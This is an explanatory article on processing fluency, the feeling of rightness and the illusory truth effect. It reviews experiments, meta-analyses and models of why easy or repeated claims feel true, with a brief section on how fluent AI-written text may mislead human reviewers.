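# Processing fluency and the feeling of rightness as misleading signals of truth

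## What are processing fluency and the feeling of rightness?

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to perceive, understand or retrieve something. The feeling of rightness is the sense, before any reconsideration, that one's first answer is correct. Psychologists study the two together because ease tends to produce the feeling, and both can be strong even when the answer is wrong. The standard illustration is an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

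A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, most people think of 10 cents almost at once. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made this problem one of three items in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people question a tempting first answer. Of 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates, 33% solved none of the items and 17% solved all three. People who answered 10 cents thought the bat-and-ball problem was easier than those who answered correctly did. They estimated that 92% of people would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents estimated 62%.

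The ease of the sum seems to be part of why people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong. Frederick's respondents did far better on a problem with the same structure and more awkward numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. A larger follow-up by Andrew Meyer and Frederick in 2023, with 59 studies and 72,310 participants, also suggests this. Byrd summarises it in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* as showing that most people probably reach the wrong answer by subtracting 1.00 from 1.10, and often know that they did so. An easy calculation with a plausible result is enough to make an answer feel right, even when people know they calculated it.

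It is also hard to dislodge. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) describes a version from the follow-up, with prices in whole dollars, that gave people the answer and asked them to type the number 5 in the blank. Even then, 23% got it wrong. Some may have been careless or joking, and the blog's author would have liked to see a version with money at stake. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* recounts an experiment that is harder to explain away. One group worked out the two prices, and most arrived at 100 dollars and 10 dollars. Another group only read those prices. The researchers then asked everyone whether the prices differed by 100 dollars. Three-quarters of those who had produced the prices wrongly said yes, but hardly anyone who had read them did. Both groups faced the same subtraction, so poor arithmetic cannot account for the gap.

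Practice helps surprisingly little. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave 62 people 50 variants of the problem, with time to reconsider each answer but no feedback. Thirty-eight of them gave mostly wrong answers from start to finish. They were evidently reading the questions, because participants' final answers were right 99% of the time on control problems, where the tempting answer was also the correct one. Ten participants worked out how to solve the problem, always before the twentieth variant, and from then on their first hunch was mostly correct.

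### Monitoring and control

Most adults can do the subtraction that exposes the error. To explain why they skip it, psychologists turn to metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and regulating the effort put into it.

The usual starting point is Nelson and Narens's (1990) model in *Metamemory*, which divides cognition into two levels. Reading, remembering and calculating happen at the object level, while the meta-level holds a model of how that work is going. Information flows both ways between the levels, which Nelson and Narens compare to a telephone handset. In monitoring, which is like listening, the state of the work at the object level updates the model at the meta-level. In control, which is like speaking, the meta-level starts, continues or ends an activity. Control by itself brings back no information, so monitoring has to be a separate part of Nelson and Narens's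 model.

Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, give the example of a visitor to Paris who studies the Metro map and memorises the station where they need to change trains. This is object-level work. On the train, the visitor notices two stations with similar names and begins to doubt having memorised the right one, which is monitoring. Because of this doubt, the visitor asks another passenger, which is control.

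In the model's account of the bat-and-ball problem, the object level yields "10 cents", monitoring registers that the answer came easily and seems right, and control ends the work before the answer is checked. Ackerman and Thompson give two other possible reasons for the mistake. The feeling of rightness may be weak but still enough to satisfy someone with modest standards, or the person may not care enough about the answer to spend more time on it. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that the feeling was strong. People report somewhat less confidence on problems of this kind than on matched problems without a competing answer, so the error does not go entirely unnoticed.

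People can control their learning only as well as they can monitor it. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which college students could study each item on a list for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall every item. They then recalled 49% of the items. The students had used a feeling of mastery to decide how long to study, and they felt it before they had learned the whole list.

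### Why monitoring relies on cues

According to the cue-utilization view, such feelings come from inferences based on cues. Koriat (1997) contrasted this view with the earlier idea that they come from direct access to memory, as if a person could inspect a stored item and see how strong it was. The tip-of-the-tongue state seems to support direct access, because someone who cannot produce a name may still be certain of knowing it, and such feelings predict later recall or recognition moderately well. Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, argues that the person is still making an inference. The mind draws on cues such as how readily related material comes up, but only the resulting feeling is conscious, so it feels like direct perception.

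Ackerman (2019) states in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments* that people cannot directly read the quality of their own thinking. They also cannot compare an answer with the truth unless they already have the truth, in which case the comparison is pointless. They must therefore use something available at the time, such as speed, effort or a sense of recognition.

The best evidence for cue utilization comes from cases in which judgement and performance diverge. Ackerman and Thompson cite work on anagrams. A scrambled word that is easy to pronounce, such as HIWEN, is harder to solve than the same letters in the order HNWEI, yet people judge it to be easier. They would make this mistake if they relied on ease of pronunciation, but not if they could read difficulty directly. Cues can also omit something important. Ackerman describes an experiment in which some people solved problems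 with four answer options and others had to type in their own answers. The options raised the success rate, but confidence did not reflect the difference and instead tracked how long each answer took in both groups.

Koriat separates two kinds of monitoring judgement. Experience-based judgements rest on a feeling whose source the person cannot identify, while information-based judgements rest on reasons the person could give, such as "I took two years of chemistry, so I ought to know this." Judgements based on fluency are experience-based. This makes fluency hard to correct for, because people can discount a reason they know they are using more easily than an influence they have not noticed.

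### Kinds of fluency and related feelings

Ease can arise at different points between seeing a claim and accepting it. *Perceptual fluency* is the ease of perceiving something's physical form. A notice in clear black print is easier to read than a faded photocopy of it. *Conceptual fluency* is the ease of grasping meaning. A sentence about a dentist is easier to understand after a paragraph about toothache. *Answer fluency* is how quickly and easily an answer comes to mind. Someone may recall their own telephone number effortlessly but struggle to recall the number of a previous home.

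Researchers usually measure answer fluency by response time, and people tend to be more confident in faster answers. But response time is an imperfect measure. Ackerman points out that people may lower their standards the longer they work on a problem, and eventually accept an answer they would have rejected at the start. They would then have low confidence in slow answers even if they weren't using speed as a cue. Both processes may be at work, and they are difficult to separate.

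*Familiarity* is the sense of having met something before. A face can seem familiar even to someone who cannot say whose it is. Familiar things are usually easy to process, which helps explain the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. *Coherence* is the sense that the parts of something fit together. A colleague's account of a missed meeting seems coherent if the late train, the dead phone battery and the time of arrival all agree. The account may still be false, since a careful liar would make sure that the details agreed.

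The *feeling of rightness* concerns the correctness of one's own first answer, whereas fluency, familiarity and coherence concern the material or the experience of processing it. A person who writes a crossword answer in ink without looking at the crossing letters has a strong feeling of rightness. Psychologists measure it with the two-response procedure, in which people give a quick answer, rate how right it feels and then reconsider without a time limit.

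Ease is still a valid cue overall, according to Ackerman, because people solve easy problems quickly and correctly. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, notes that ease often accompanies correct memory and perception but can create an illusion of correctness in hurried reasoning. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is associated with truth in a given environment, so the same feeling can have high validity in one setting and almost none in another.

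### Measuring errors of confidence

A person's confidence can go wrong in more than one way. *Calibration* is how closely average confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Someone who is 80% confident on average and gets 60% right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *Resolution* is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A person who reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% right has perfect calibration but no resolution, because the ratings don't indicate which answers are wrong. Improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. In a study that Ackerman and Thompson review, training students to solve difficult logic problems reduced their overconfidence but left them no better at telling their right answers from wrong ones.

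*Response bias* is a general readiness to say "true", separate from the ability to tell true from false. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, makes this distinction precise. Suppose a checker decides whether to accept each answer by the strength of the impression it gives. For wrong answers, this strength follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For right answers, the distribution is also normal with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 1. The checker accepts any answer with a strength above 1. That threshold is one standard deviation above the mean for wrong answers, so the checker accepts about 16% of them. It equals the mean for right answers, so the checker accepts 50% of those.

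If fluent wording adds 0.5 to the evidence for every answer and the checker keeps the same threshold, the checker's acceptance rate rises to 31% for wrong answers and 69% for right ones. The distance between the two means is still 1, and a randomly chosen right answer still makes a stronger impression than a randomly chosen wrong one 76% of the time. The checker therefore accepts more answers but is no better at telling right from wrong. If only the wrong answers gain the fluent wording, the means move closer together and the checker gets worse at telling them apart.

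| Wording | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Chance that a right answer makes the stronger impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16% | 50% | 76% |
| Fluent for all answers | 31% | 69% | 76% |
| Fluent for wrong answers only | 31% | 50% | 64% |

Whether the uniform shift does harm depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the share of correct decisions rises slightly, from 67% to 69%, because the checker was too strict to begin with. But wrong answers now make up 31% of what the checker accepts, up from 24%. The shift therefore does harm if accepting a wrong answer is much worse, as it may be with a drug dose or a bridge design.

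Fluency experiments use different rating scales, so researchers often report a standardised effect size such as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, adjusted slightly for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart, as in the example.

These distinctions matter for an overseer, meaning a person who must accept, reject or correct an AI system's output. Language models can write grammatical, well-organised prose whether or not the content is correct, so ease of reading may do little to help an overseer tell good answers from bad ones. An overseer who has learned from human authors to associate clear writing with competence may continue to do so with text where that association no longer holds. If a summary reads easily and feels right, the overseer may also never open the document it summarises,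 just as most people never do the subtraction in the bat-and-ball problem. Overseers may review many answers, and for every 1,000 wrong ones, the uniform shift in the example would lead them to accept about 150 more.

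## How much does repetition raise belief, and who is protected?

Repeating a claim makes it easier to process, and psychologists have measured the effect on belief since 1977, when Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked people to judge whether plausible but obscure statements were true. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, quote two of the statements: "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, an article on repeated opinions, recounts that participants judged more statements two and four weeks after the first session, some new and some repeated from earlier sessions. Truth ratings of the repeated statements rose with each session, and the rise did not depend on whether they were true.

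Most later experiments follow the three-phase design described in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026). In the exposure phase, people read statements, sort them by topic or rate how interesting they are. A delay of a few minutes to several weeks follows. In the judgement phase, they rate the truth of statements, half of them old and half new. The illusory truth effect is the average rating of the old statements minus the average rating of the new ones. Careful experimenters rotate the material so that statements that are old for some participants are new for others. The old and new statements then have the same content across participants, so the difference in ratings must come from the earlier exposure.

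### The size of the effect

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. After correction for small-study effects, repetition raised belief by an average of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). In Hassan and Barber's experiments, participants' average ratings of new statements had a standard deviation of about 0.66 on a scale from 1 to 6, so an effect of 0.37 would move a rating by about a quarter of a point. That could lead an undecided person to believe a claim, but would rarely persuade someone who firmly disbelieves it.

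The correction was necessary because significant results seem too common in the published studies. An earlier review by Henderson and colleagues found that 96% of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results. When a true effect is small, some studies should miss it by chance, especially those with few participants. Ye and colleagues checked for missing nonsignificant results with a funnel plot, which plots each effect size against its precision. If researchers publish everything, the imprecise results should scatter evenly around the average. Here they clustered on the positive, significant side. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a regression of effect sizes on their squared standard errors to estimate the effect size in a perfectly precise study.

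This method becomes less accurate when true effects differ a lot between studies, as they do here, so the figure of 0.37 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Many articles also omitted statistics that the calculation needs, so Ye and colleagues had to estimate the correlation between old and new ratings for 282 of the 366 effects. Using the lowest and highest correlations from other studies gave averages between 0.35 and 0.44. They rated only 43 studies as having a low risk of bias, mainly because the others had not registered their analysis plans in advance. Effect sizes in those 43 studies did not differ significantly from the rest. An older meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, covering studies up to 2006, put the difference between old and new statements at 0.53. The new estimate is about 30% lower, but no plausible choice in the analysis brings it near zero.

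The average effect, however, is a poor guide to the effect in any one setting. Ye and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at about 0.07 within studies and 0.13 between studies, which gives a total standard deviation of about 0.45, larger than the average effect. If the true effects are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about −0.5 and 1.25, and about one in five is negative. Part of this spread may be an artefact, because g depends on how much ratings vary in each study as well as on how far repetition moves them. But differences in design, material and procedure accounted for about 37% of the variance between studies.

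### Which conditions change it

The first encounter with a claim makes the most difference to belief. The table gives Ye and colleagues' averages for several groups of studies. The averages are not adjusted for other differences between the groups, so small gaps between them mean little.

| Condition | Average effect (g) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 309 |
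| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| Passive reading or listening at first exposure | 0.47 | 73 |
| Unrelated task at first exposure | 0.42 | 213 |
| Truth judgement at first exposure | 0.10 | 78 |
| No cue to truth at first exposure | 0.43 | 287 |
| Cue that the statement is true | 0.70 | 33 |
| Cue that the statement is false | −0.18 | 40 |
| Statements that are in fact true | 0.46 | 83 |
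| Statements that are in fact false | 0.33 | 81 |

People who judged each statement's truth when they first saw it later showed little or no effect of repetition, and the confidence interval for the effect in that group includes zero. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* reports the same protection whether people had seen little or much advertising. But Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which the protection disappeared after about two days. This would explain why Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found an effect even though their participants had judged every statement at first sight. Those participants did not see any of the statements again for two weeks.

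Cues that a statement was false reversed the average effect, so that people rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones. Some experimenters told participants that a particular speaker was unreliable, some added words such as "it is unlikely that", and others corrected the statement afterwards. Delayed corrections reduced the effect of repetition most, while labels had no reliable influence on it. This ranking is tentative because there were only seven effect sizes for delayed corrections and five for labels.

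The smaller effect for headlines may be due more to how researchers chose them than to news itself. In trivia experiments, researchers usually choose statements that participants find neither clearly true nor clearly false, whereas in headline experiments they often choose headlines for their relevance to misinformation. Repetition raises belief less when readers already doubt a headline. The look of a social media post may also make readers more skeptical.

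The effect of repetition did not differ significantly between true and false statements once Ye and colleagues accounted for the other conditions. In most experiments, then, repetition seems to produce a response bias, a general tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. Reworded statements with the same meaning gained at least as much belief as exact repetitions, although only 16 effect sizes came from such designs.

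The evidence on timing is less clear. Henderson concluded in a doctoral thesis that the effect is robust but shrinks over time. In Ye and colleagues' data, it averaged 0.46 with no delay and 0.25 after more than a week, but the values in between did not fall steadily, and the comparisons depended on other features of the studies. It is also uncertain how much the effect depends on seeing old and new claims together. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites an experiment in which the effect appeared reliably only when lists mixed the two. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference, but they had only five effect sizes from experiments that gave old and new statements to different people.

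### More repetitions, and more confidence

Most experiments show a claim once before the test. Advertisers and politicians repeat their claims far more often, so Hassan and Barber tested what the extra repetitions add. In the larger of their two designs, people saw trivia statements for four seconds at a time and rated how interesting they were. Each statement appeared 1, 9, 18 or 27 times in a session of about 440 trials. A week later, 57 participants rated how true these statements and some new ones were, on a scale from 1 to 6.

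| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The first exposure added 0.62 points, the next eight added 0.52, and the last 18 added 0.09. An earlier experiment with up to nine exposures gave a similar curve, and in both a logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Each doubling of exposures adds about the same amount on a logarithmic curve. The data don't establish that belief keeps rising indefinitely at an ever slower rate, as such a curve implies. Hassan and Barber compared the logarithmic curve only with a straight line, and no difference among 9, 18 and 27 exposures was statistically significant. A curve that levels off completely after about nine exposures would fit the averages just as well. The samples were also small, and many people dropped out between sessions.

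Repetition can backfire when people notice its purpose. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who put the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty into a newspaper interview one, three, five or seven times. Repetition increased belief in the claim, but it also reduced belief by making readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt at persuasion. Participants in a trivia experiment have no such reason to be suspicious. The laboratory curve therefore fits claims that people come across in different places better than a slogan that one speaker keeps repeating.

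Repetition raises confidence as well as belief. Stump and colleagues (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, analysed three data sets containing 29,490 judgements by 247 German students. Participants first sorted statements into categories of knowledge. Ten minutes later they judged a mix of old and new statements as true or false, and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 6. They did the same with different statements a week later. Confidence was 0.62 to 0.75 points higher for repeated statements after ten minutes, and 0.15 to 0.30 points higher after a week.

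Repetition raises belief in true and false statements by similar amounts, so accuracy does not rise to match the added confidence. Calibration therefore gets worse, unless people were underconfident to begin with.

After ten minutes, people were also more confident when they judged a repeated statement to be *false*. Stump and colleagues suggest that repeatedly correcting someone might therefore strengthen the belief that the correction is meant to change. This goes well beyond their data, because the statements were trivia that nobody had a stake in and the extra confidence in "false" answers had disappeared a week later. The sorting task may also have led participants to decide early on that they doubted a statement, and remembering that decision would make them more confident that the statement was false.

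### Does knowledge protect?

Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made statements seem truer even when people knew better, judging by existing norms and by a knowledge test at the end of the experiment. They called this knowledge neglect. Researchers had long assumed that the illusory truth effect requires ignorance. Fazio and colleagues tested this assumption with statements that contradict common knowledge, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard".

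They then compared two accounts of how knowledge and fluency combine. Both use three probabilities. *K* is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge and answers correctly, *F* is the chance that they rely on fluency and answer "true", and *G* is the chance that they guess "true" when they use neither. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and turn to fluency only if they find nothing. In the fluency-first model, they search their memory only if they have not already relied on fluency. The chance of accepting a false statement is then:

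- Knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]
- Fluency first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

For a true statement, it makes no difference whether knowledge or fluency comes first. A person rejects the statement only if they fail to retrieve the knowledge, do not rely on fluency and then guess "false", and the chance of all three is the same in either order. The models therefore disagree only about false statements. Suppose that *K* is 0.6 and *G* is 0.5, and that repetition raises *F* from 0 to 0.2.

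| | New | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| False statements accepted | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| Difference | 60 points | 60 points | 48 points |

In the knowledge-first model, repetition produces only a response bias. In the fluency-first model, people sometimes answer without using what they know, and the difference shrinks. Only the fluency-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data. Calio and colleagues later found the same result in a laboratory experiment.

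Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, traced this result to an assumption in both models that people are as likely to know that a false statement is false as that a true one is true. This assumption can fail even when both statements concern the same fact. Almost anyone can reject the claim that the Mediterranean is the largest ocean on Earth, but more people would accept the claim if it named the Atlantic. If people know the answer for fewer of the false statements, they have to judge more of them without knowledge. Repetition then raises acceptance of false statements more than acceptance of true ones, even if everyone consults their knowledge first.

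When Schmidt and Heck allowed knowledge to differ between true and false statements, the knowledge-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data well. It estimated that participants knew 68% of the supposedly known true statements but only 26% of the false ones, although the second figure could be anywhere from 5% to 48%.

Schmidt and Heck then ran three experiments, telling participants that either a minority or a majority of the statements were true. This should change how people guess but not what they know, which makes the models easier to separate. In one condition of the first experiment, repetition raised acceptance of known false statements from 15% to 25%, and of known true ones from 71% to 75%. Acceptance rose more for false statements than for true ones in five of the six conditions across the experiments. The fluency-first model predicts this pattern, but so does a knowledge-first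 model with unequal knowledge, and Schmidt and Heck could not reject either. They also caution that *F* may capture familiarity or recognition as well as fluency. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (December 2025) also revisits the claim that fluency dominates.

It is well established that repetition makes people more likely to accept statements that most of them could be expected to reject. It is much less clear that those who accept such a statement know the right answer and ignore it. Some may not know it, and even a correct answer on a multiple-choice test doesn't prove that they do, because it can be a lucky guess.

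Knowledge seems to help when people use it early. Hassan and Barber cite work by Brashier and colleagues in which checking the facts at first exposure reduced the later effect of repetition, at least for people who knew enough to check. Age may matter too. Brashier (2018) found in two experiments that older adults showed the effect only for claims they lacked knowledge about, whereas young adults showed it whether or not they had the knowledge. This does not mean older people are less susceptible in general, since the effect grew with age in Hassan and Barber's first experiment, whose participants were aged 20 to 55 and mostly judged obscure trivia.

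Studies disagree about whether repetition makes extremely implausible claims more believable. Hassan and Barber cite a study that found an effect even for "The earth is a perfect square", while Ye and colleagues cite work in which repetition did not reliably help such claims. The scale of measurement may explain some of the disagreement. In *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found that when people can answer only "true" or "false", the effect is usually larger for ambiguous statements. This can happen even if repetition adds the same amount to the underlying impression of truth. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations would raise acceptance of an ambiguous claim from 50% to 62%, but acceptance of an absurd one only from 2% to 4%, which an experiment could easily miss.

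Disagreeing with a claim does not fully protect people from the effect of repetition either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that people who accept climate science found sceptical claims more believable when they had seen them before.

### Ability, incentives and individual differences

The evidence that intelligence or effort offers better protection is weak. Zajdler and Schnuerch describe a series of large studies by De keersmaecker and colleagues, who measured cognitive ability, preference for deliberation over intuition, and need for closure (the desire for a firm answer). None of these changed the size of the effect. Researchers have found it in people aged 5 to 80 and in professional fact-checkers. According to Ye and colleagues, it persists even when people have an incentive to be accurate. *The Role of Motivation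 and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a thesis, reports that a motivational cue made no difference, even when participants had relevant knowledge.

Some other studies did find that personality matters. Stump and colleagues found that preference for deliberation and need for closure were both related to the effect, more so after ten minutes than after a week. Newman and colleagues found that need for cognition, or enjoyment of thinking, was related to it in one experiment but not in the next. Zajdler and Schnuerch suspect that many of these contradictions arise because experiments often measure individuals poorly. A study can estimate the average effect well and still be a poor measure of which participants are more susceptible.

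They describe the problem with a signal-to-noise ratio, γ. This is the standard deviation of true effects between people divided by the standard deviation of one person's ratings from statement to statement. If each person rates *L* old and *L* new statements, the reliability of the individual scores is:

γ² / (γ² + 2/*L*)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between people's scores if they took the same test twice. In 32 studies, γ ranged from 0.03 to 0.81, with a median of 0.41. At the median, a study needs about 36 statements of each kind to reach a reliability of 0.75. When γ is 0.03, 100 statements of each kind give a reliability of only 0.04. A true correlation of 0.30 between the effect and some trait would then appear as about 0.06, and in most studies researchers would report no relationship.

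The null results for cognitive ability are therefore weaker evidence than their large samples suggest, because adding participants does not make each person's score more reliable. But the higher ratios show that people differ in susceptibility. Zajdler and Schnuerch cite evidence that some people show no true effect while others show a positive one, and that nobody becomes consistently more sceptical of repeated claims. Researchers have yet to identify who the resistant people are. The analysis also used only each participant's first measurement, so these ratios do not establish that the same people would be resistant months later.

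### Do warnings work?

Ye and colleagues found no benefit from warning people that some statements might be false. The average effect of repetition was 0.34 in studies that gave the warning before exposure and 0.44 in those that did not, but the difference was not significant once they allowed for other conditions. For warnings given before the judgement phase, the average was 0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without one.

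Individual experiments have given more encouraging results. In the first of three online experiments in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (2026), Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani told some participants that half of the statements were false. The warning reduced the illusory truth effect by lowering credibility ratings for repeated statements but not for new ones. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz also found a smaller effect when people expected falsehoods. They note that common experimental procedures already alert participants to possible falsehoods, so the usual results may underestimate the effect of repetition in daily life. In *Unveiling the truth* (2017), Nadarevic and Aßfalg explained the illusory truth effect to participants and asked them to prevent it, which reduced but did not eliminate it.

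The experiments are better evidence on whether warnings reduce the effect than the null result of the meta-analysis, because when only the warning varies, a difference can be attributed to it. Ye and colleagues had to compare studies that also differed in many other ways. For 162 of the 366 effect sizes, they could not tell whether participants had been warned before exposure, and for 259 they could not tell whether there was a warning in the judgement phase. They also excluded studies of interventions intended to reduce the effect, so their comparison mostly concerns routine remarks in the instructions. Such remarks may add little when participants already have to rate each statement's truth.

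The timing of a warning probably also matters. Ye and colleagues report that, in work by Jalbert and colleagues, a warning helped only when it came with the instructions for the first reading. A warning just before the judgement may come too late, because people have already read the statements without much suspicion.

In their other two experiments, Navarrete and colleagues placed the same obscure statements among fillers that were either blatantly true or blatantly false. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants rated the obscure statements higher among the true fillers, whether the statements were new or repeated. The same thing happened when nobody received a warning. A doubtful claim can therefore gain credibility from the obviously true claims around it, even the first time someone reads it.

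## Why does a repeated or easily read claim feel true?

Psychologists have four main explanations for the illusory truth effect. People may mistake the ease of reading a repeated claim for a sign that it is true. They may find the claim familiar but forget where it came from. They may believe whatever they read until they find a reason to reject it. Or the first reading may link the claim's concepts in memory, so that on a second reading the claim seems to fit what they know. These explanations make different predictions about claims that are new but easy to read, and about claims that contradict something read earlier.

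### The four explanations

The most widely held explanation is that people misattribute the ease of processing a repeated claim. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, they notice this ease more readily than its cause, and so treat it as evidence for the claim. Ease can be informative, since a logical argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, but repetition produces it whether or not the claim is true. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their judgements of truth, as one would expect if they overlook the cause of the ease. If this explanation is right, anything else that makes a claim easier to process should also make it seem truer, and the effect should shrink when people recognise why the claim feels easy and discount that feeling.

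Other explanations give memory a larger role. Henderson (2021), in *Dispelling illusions of truth*, traces them to Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, who thought that people infer truth from how often they have met a claim. In 1979 Bacon found that people gave repeated statements higher truth ratings only when they recognised them as repeated. Begg, Armour and Kerr showed in 1985 that a familiar topic could be enough. Their participants heard topics such as a hen's body temperature, and later rated full statements on those topics as truer than statements on other topics. Because they had heard only the topics, they could not have been remembering earlier claims. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2025), in *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments*, report that statements people think they have met before typically seem truer, although this depends on the state of memory behind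 the judgement.

Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) separated the familiarity of a statement from recollection of its source. Someone who remembers that a claim came from a known liar can reject it, but someone who has forgotten the source may only notice that the claim sounds familiar. Arkes and colleagues suggested that people who forget the source may also assume that the repetitions came from independent sources, which would be a good reason to believe the claim.

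Forgotten sources cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect appears within minutes and even when people correctly remember reading the statement in the experiment. If forgetting sources caused the effect, it should also grow as people forget where they read things, but in *The Trajectory of Truth* it shrank over delays of up to a month. In a master's thesis, Koger predicted a larger effect in people with weaker memory for sources but did not find one. *Reading is believing* gives some support to the role of forgetting. Its undergraduate participants read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source, and repetition made both sets seem more valid, even when participants remembered little about the statements or their sources. Forgetting a bad source may therefore prevent people from correcting for familiarity without itself making the claim convincing.

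The third explanation is that people believe claims by default. Gilbert argued in 1991 that people initially believe any idea they entertain and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. Someone who read a false statement in a quiz would then still partly believe it unless they went on to reject it. Belief also has wider effects than a feeling of ease, because people draw further conclusions from what they believe. Someone who believes it is sunny outside will also conclude that it is daytime, without having read anything about the time of day.

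Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, proposed that people judge a statement's truth by whether it has coherent references in memory. For example, most people have nothing in memory that connects the Roe River with the Missouri. Reading the claim that the Roe flows into the Missouri creates a link, and at the second reading the two rivers seem to belong together. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, describe the theory as a network whose links can be excitatory or inhibitory. An excitatory link between two active concepts makes the network more coherent, and an inhibitory link makes it less coherent.

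The table gives the prediction of each mechanism if it worked alone.

| Explanation | A new claim in clear print | A new claim that contradicts an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Misattributed ease | Seems truer | Seems truer, or no different |
| Familiarity | No different | Seems truer, or no different |
| Belief by default | No different | Seems less true |
| Referential theory | No different | Seems less true |

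### Ease without repetition

Misattributed ease is the only explanation that predicts clear print should make a new claim more believable. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) credit *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) as the first test of whether ease explains the effect of repetition. Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. On a white background, some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Participants judged the easier statements true more often than chance, and the harder ones true at chance level. The colour of the print has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so ease seemed to be the cause. The effect was small, however, at about *d* = 0.13. A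 study needs about 460 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a within-person difference of that size.

Later work casts doubt on the contrast effect. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments based on a 2008 study by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke. The earlier study had suggested that ease of reading matters most when it is unexpected, as when a clear statement follows several faint ones. Aktepe and Heck varied how many clear or faint statements appeared in a row, and had some participants calibrate their screens first. Neither contrast nor a sudden change in contrast affected truth judgements, even though people read the high-contrast statements faster. After combining their results with the published studies, they concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

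Rhyme may also make a claim more believable. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, asked people to judge unfamiliar aphorisms either in their original rhyming form, such as "Woes unite foes", or in an equivalent form without the rhyme, such as "Woes unite enemies". People found the two versions equally comprehensible but rated the rhyming one as more accurate. In a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned participants to distinguish an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning. This fits the prediction that people discount ease once they know its cause. But the equal comprehensibility ratings suggest that any added ease came from the sound, and people may simply have liked the rhyming versions more. Few researchers have followed up on rhyme, although Filkuková and Klempe (2013) found a similar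 advantage for rhyming advertising slogans.

Photographs can have a similar influence even when they provide no evidence. A photo of a bowl of macadamia nuts does not help anyone decide whether macadamias and peaches belong to the same evolutionary family, but Newman and colleagues reported in 2012 that such pictures made people more likely to accept the claims beside them. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) call this "truthiness" and describe it as an effect on rapid judgements. A related picture may make a claim easier to imagine or help people think of apparent support for it. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect, but they also found that photographs made some statements seem less true. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports an experiment in which participants also saw whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown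 source. They relied on the source alone, and the pictures had no effect on judged truth.

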